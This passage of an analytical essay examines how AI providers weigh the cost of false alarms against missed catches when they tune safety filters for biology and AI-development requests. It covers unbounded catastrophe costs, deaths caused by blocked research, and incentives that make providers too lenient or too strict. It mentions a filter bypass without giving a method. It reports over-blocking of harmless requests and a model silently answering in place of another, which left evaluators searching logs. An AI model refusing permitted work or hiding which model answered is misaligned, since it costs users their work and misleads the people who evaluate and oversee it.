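### If a catastrophe has no upper limit

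If we treated an engineered pandemic as worse than any number of annoyed users, because it might end civilization, the filter would have to block everything. As R grows without limit, the cost threshold 1/(1 + R) falls to zero, and no classifier can be certain that an exchange is harmless.

One reply is that R depends on the expected harm from missing a single exchange, which is finite. Suppose a miss adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected harm is 0.01 deaths. If each victim would have lived another 40 years, or about 21 million minutes, that is an expected loss of about 210,000 minutes of life. If a false alarm wastes one minute of a user's time, R is about 210,000.

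But a finite R can still be enormous. If the miss raised the chance of the pandemic by one in 10 million, R would be 21 million, and blocking every exchange would beat filter A in the worked example. A team therefore needs a defensible range of R to average over, with an upper limit based on how much one exchange could plausibly contribute to a disaster.

Blocking can also cause deaths. Suppose research delays lead to one death for every million harmless biology requests the filter blocks. This adds a millionth of a death to the harm of each false alarm, about 21 times the value of the wasted minute, so R falls from 210,000 to about 9,500. Someone who thinks the harm from a catastrophe is unbounded should also consider that blocked research might have prevented one, for example by producing a vaccine in time. If both harms are unbounded, their ratio is undefined and no longer supports blocking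 everything.

These losses could be large. Anthropic says its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. But researchers whose requests go to Opus lose only the difference between the two models, so a millionth of a death per false alarm may be too high.

A company can also leave R unsettled and cap the share of traffic it will block. Any cap below 100% implies a finite R, so accepting a cap means giving up the claim that a catastrophe outweighs any number of false alarms. Counting the harm from blocking is the most convincing of these replies because it also gives a reason to choose a particular cap. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions was a measured average, not an announced cap.

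### Whose costs count

Even people who agree on the facts can want different values of R. Elliott and colleagues give the example of a shipment that might contain an invasive species. Consumers could suffer devastating losses if inspectors admit a contaminated shipment, but they lose little if inspectors reject a safe one. The importer loses far more than consumers do from a wrongful rejection. Choosing how much weight each side gets resembles a social planner's problem of adding up different people's welfare.

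The costs of an AI filter's errors are similarly divided:

| Who bears it | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Lost customers | Lawsuits, regulation, a suspended model |
| User | A weaker answer, interrupted work | Stricter filters or lost access afterward |
| Public | Delayed research and medicine | Most of the deaths and damage |

Suppose the provider bears a share *s* of the total cost of a miss and a share *t* of the total cost of a false alarm. A provider that considers only its own costs then uses

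provider's R = society's R × *s*/*t*.

If it bears 1% of the cost of a miss and 20% of the cost of a false alarm, its R is a twentieth of society's and its filter will be too lenient. If the shares are 10% and 5%, its R is twice society's and its filter will be too strict.

There are two reasons to expect companies to be lenient. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so *s* is small for the worst catastrophes. Competition also raises *t*, because frustrated users can leave. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Anthropic loosened its filters while observers expected it to file for a stock market listing. Commercial pressure or better classifiers could explain the change.

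The export-control episode created the opposite incentive. If Anthropic's account is right, the reported bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so the harm to the public was small. But the company's best model was offline for 19 days. A provider that fears another suspension has reason to block many harmless coding requests to prevent one harmless but embarrassing bypass, and its R for such cases can be far above society's.

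The gap is hardest to judge for the safeguard on AI development. A miss there helps a rival, so Anthropic loses whether or not the public does. The public also loses if faster progress by less careful developers is dangerous. But if competition mostly brings cheaper and more open models, the public loses from the false alarms and may even gain from the misses. Independent evaluators also lose time. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, those who used Claude Code had to search its logs to separate Fable 5's answers from the ones Opus 4.8 had given in its place.

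Outsiders could estimate a range for a provider's R if the provider published, with each update, how many false alarms the update removed and how many catches it sacrificed. For the biology filter, Anthropic has published only the percentage drop in false alarms.
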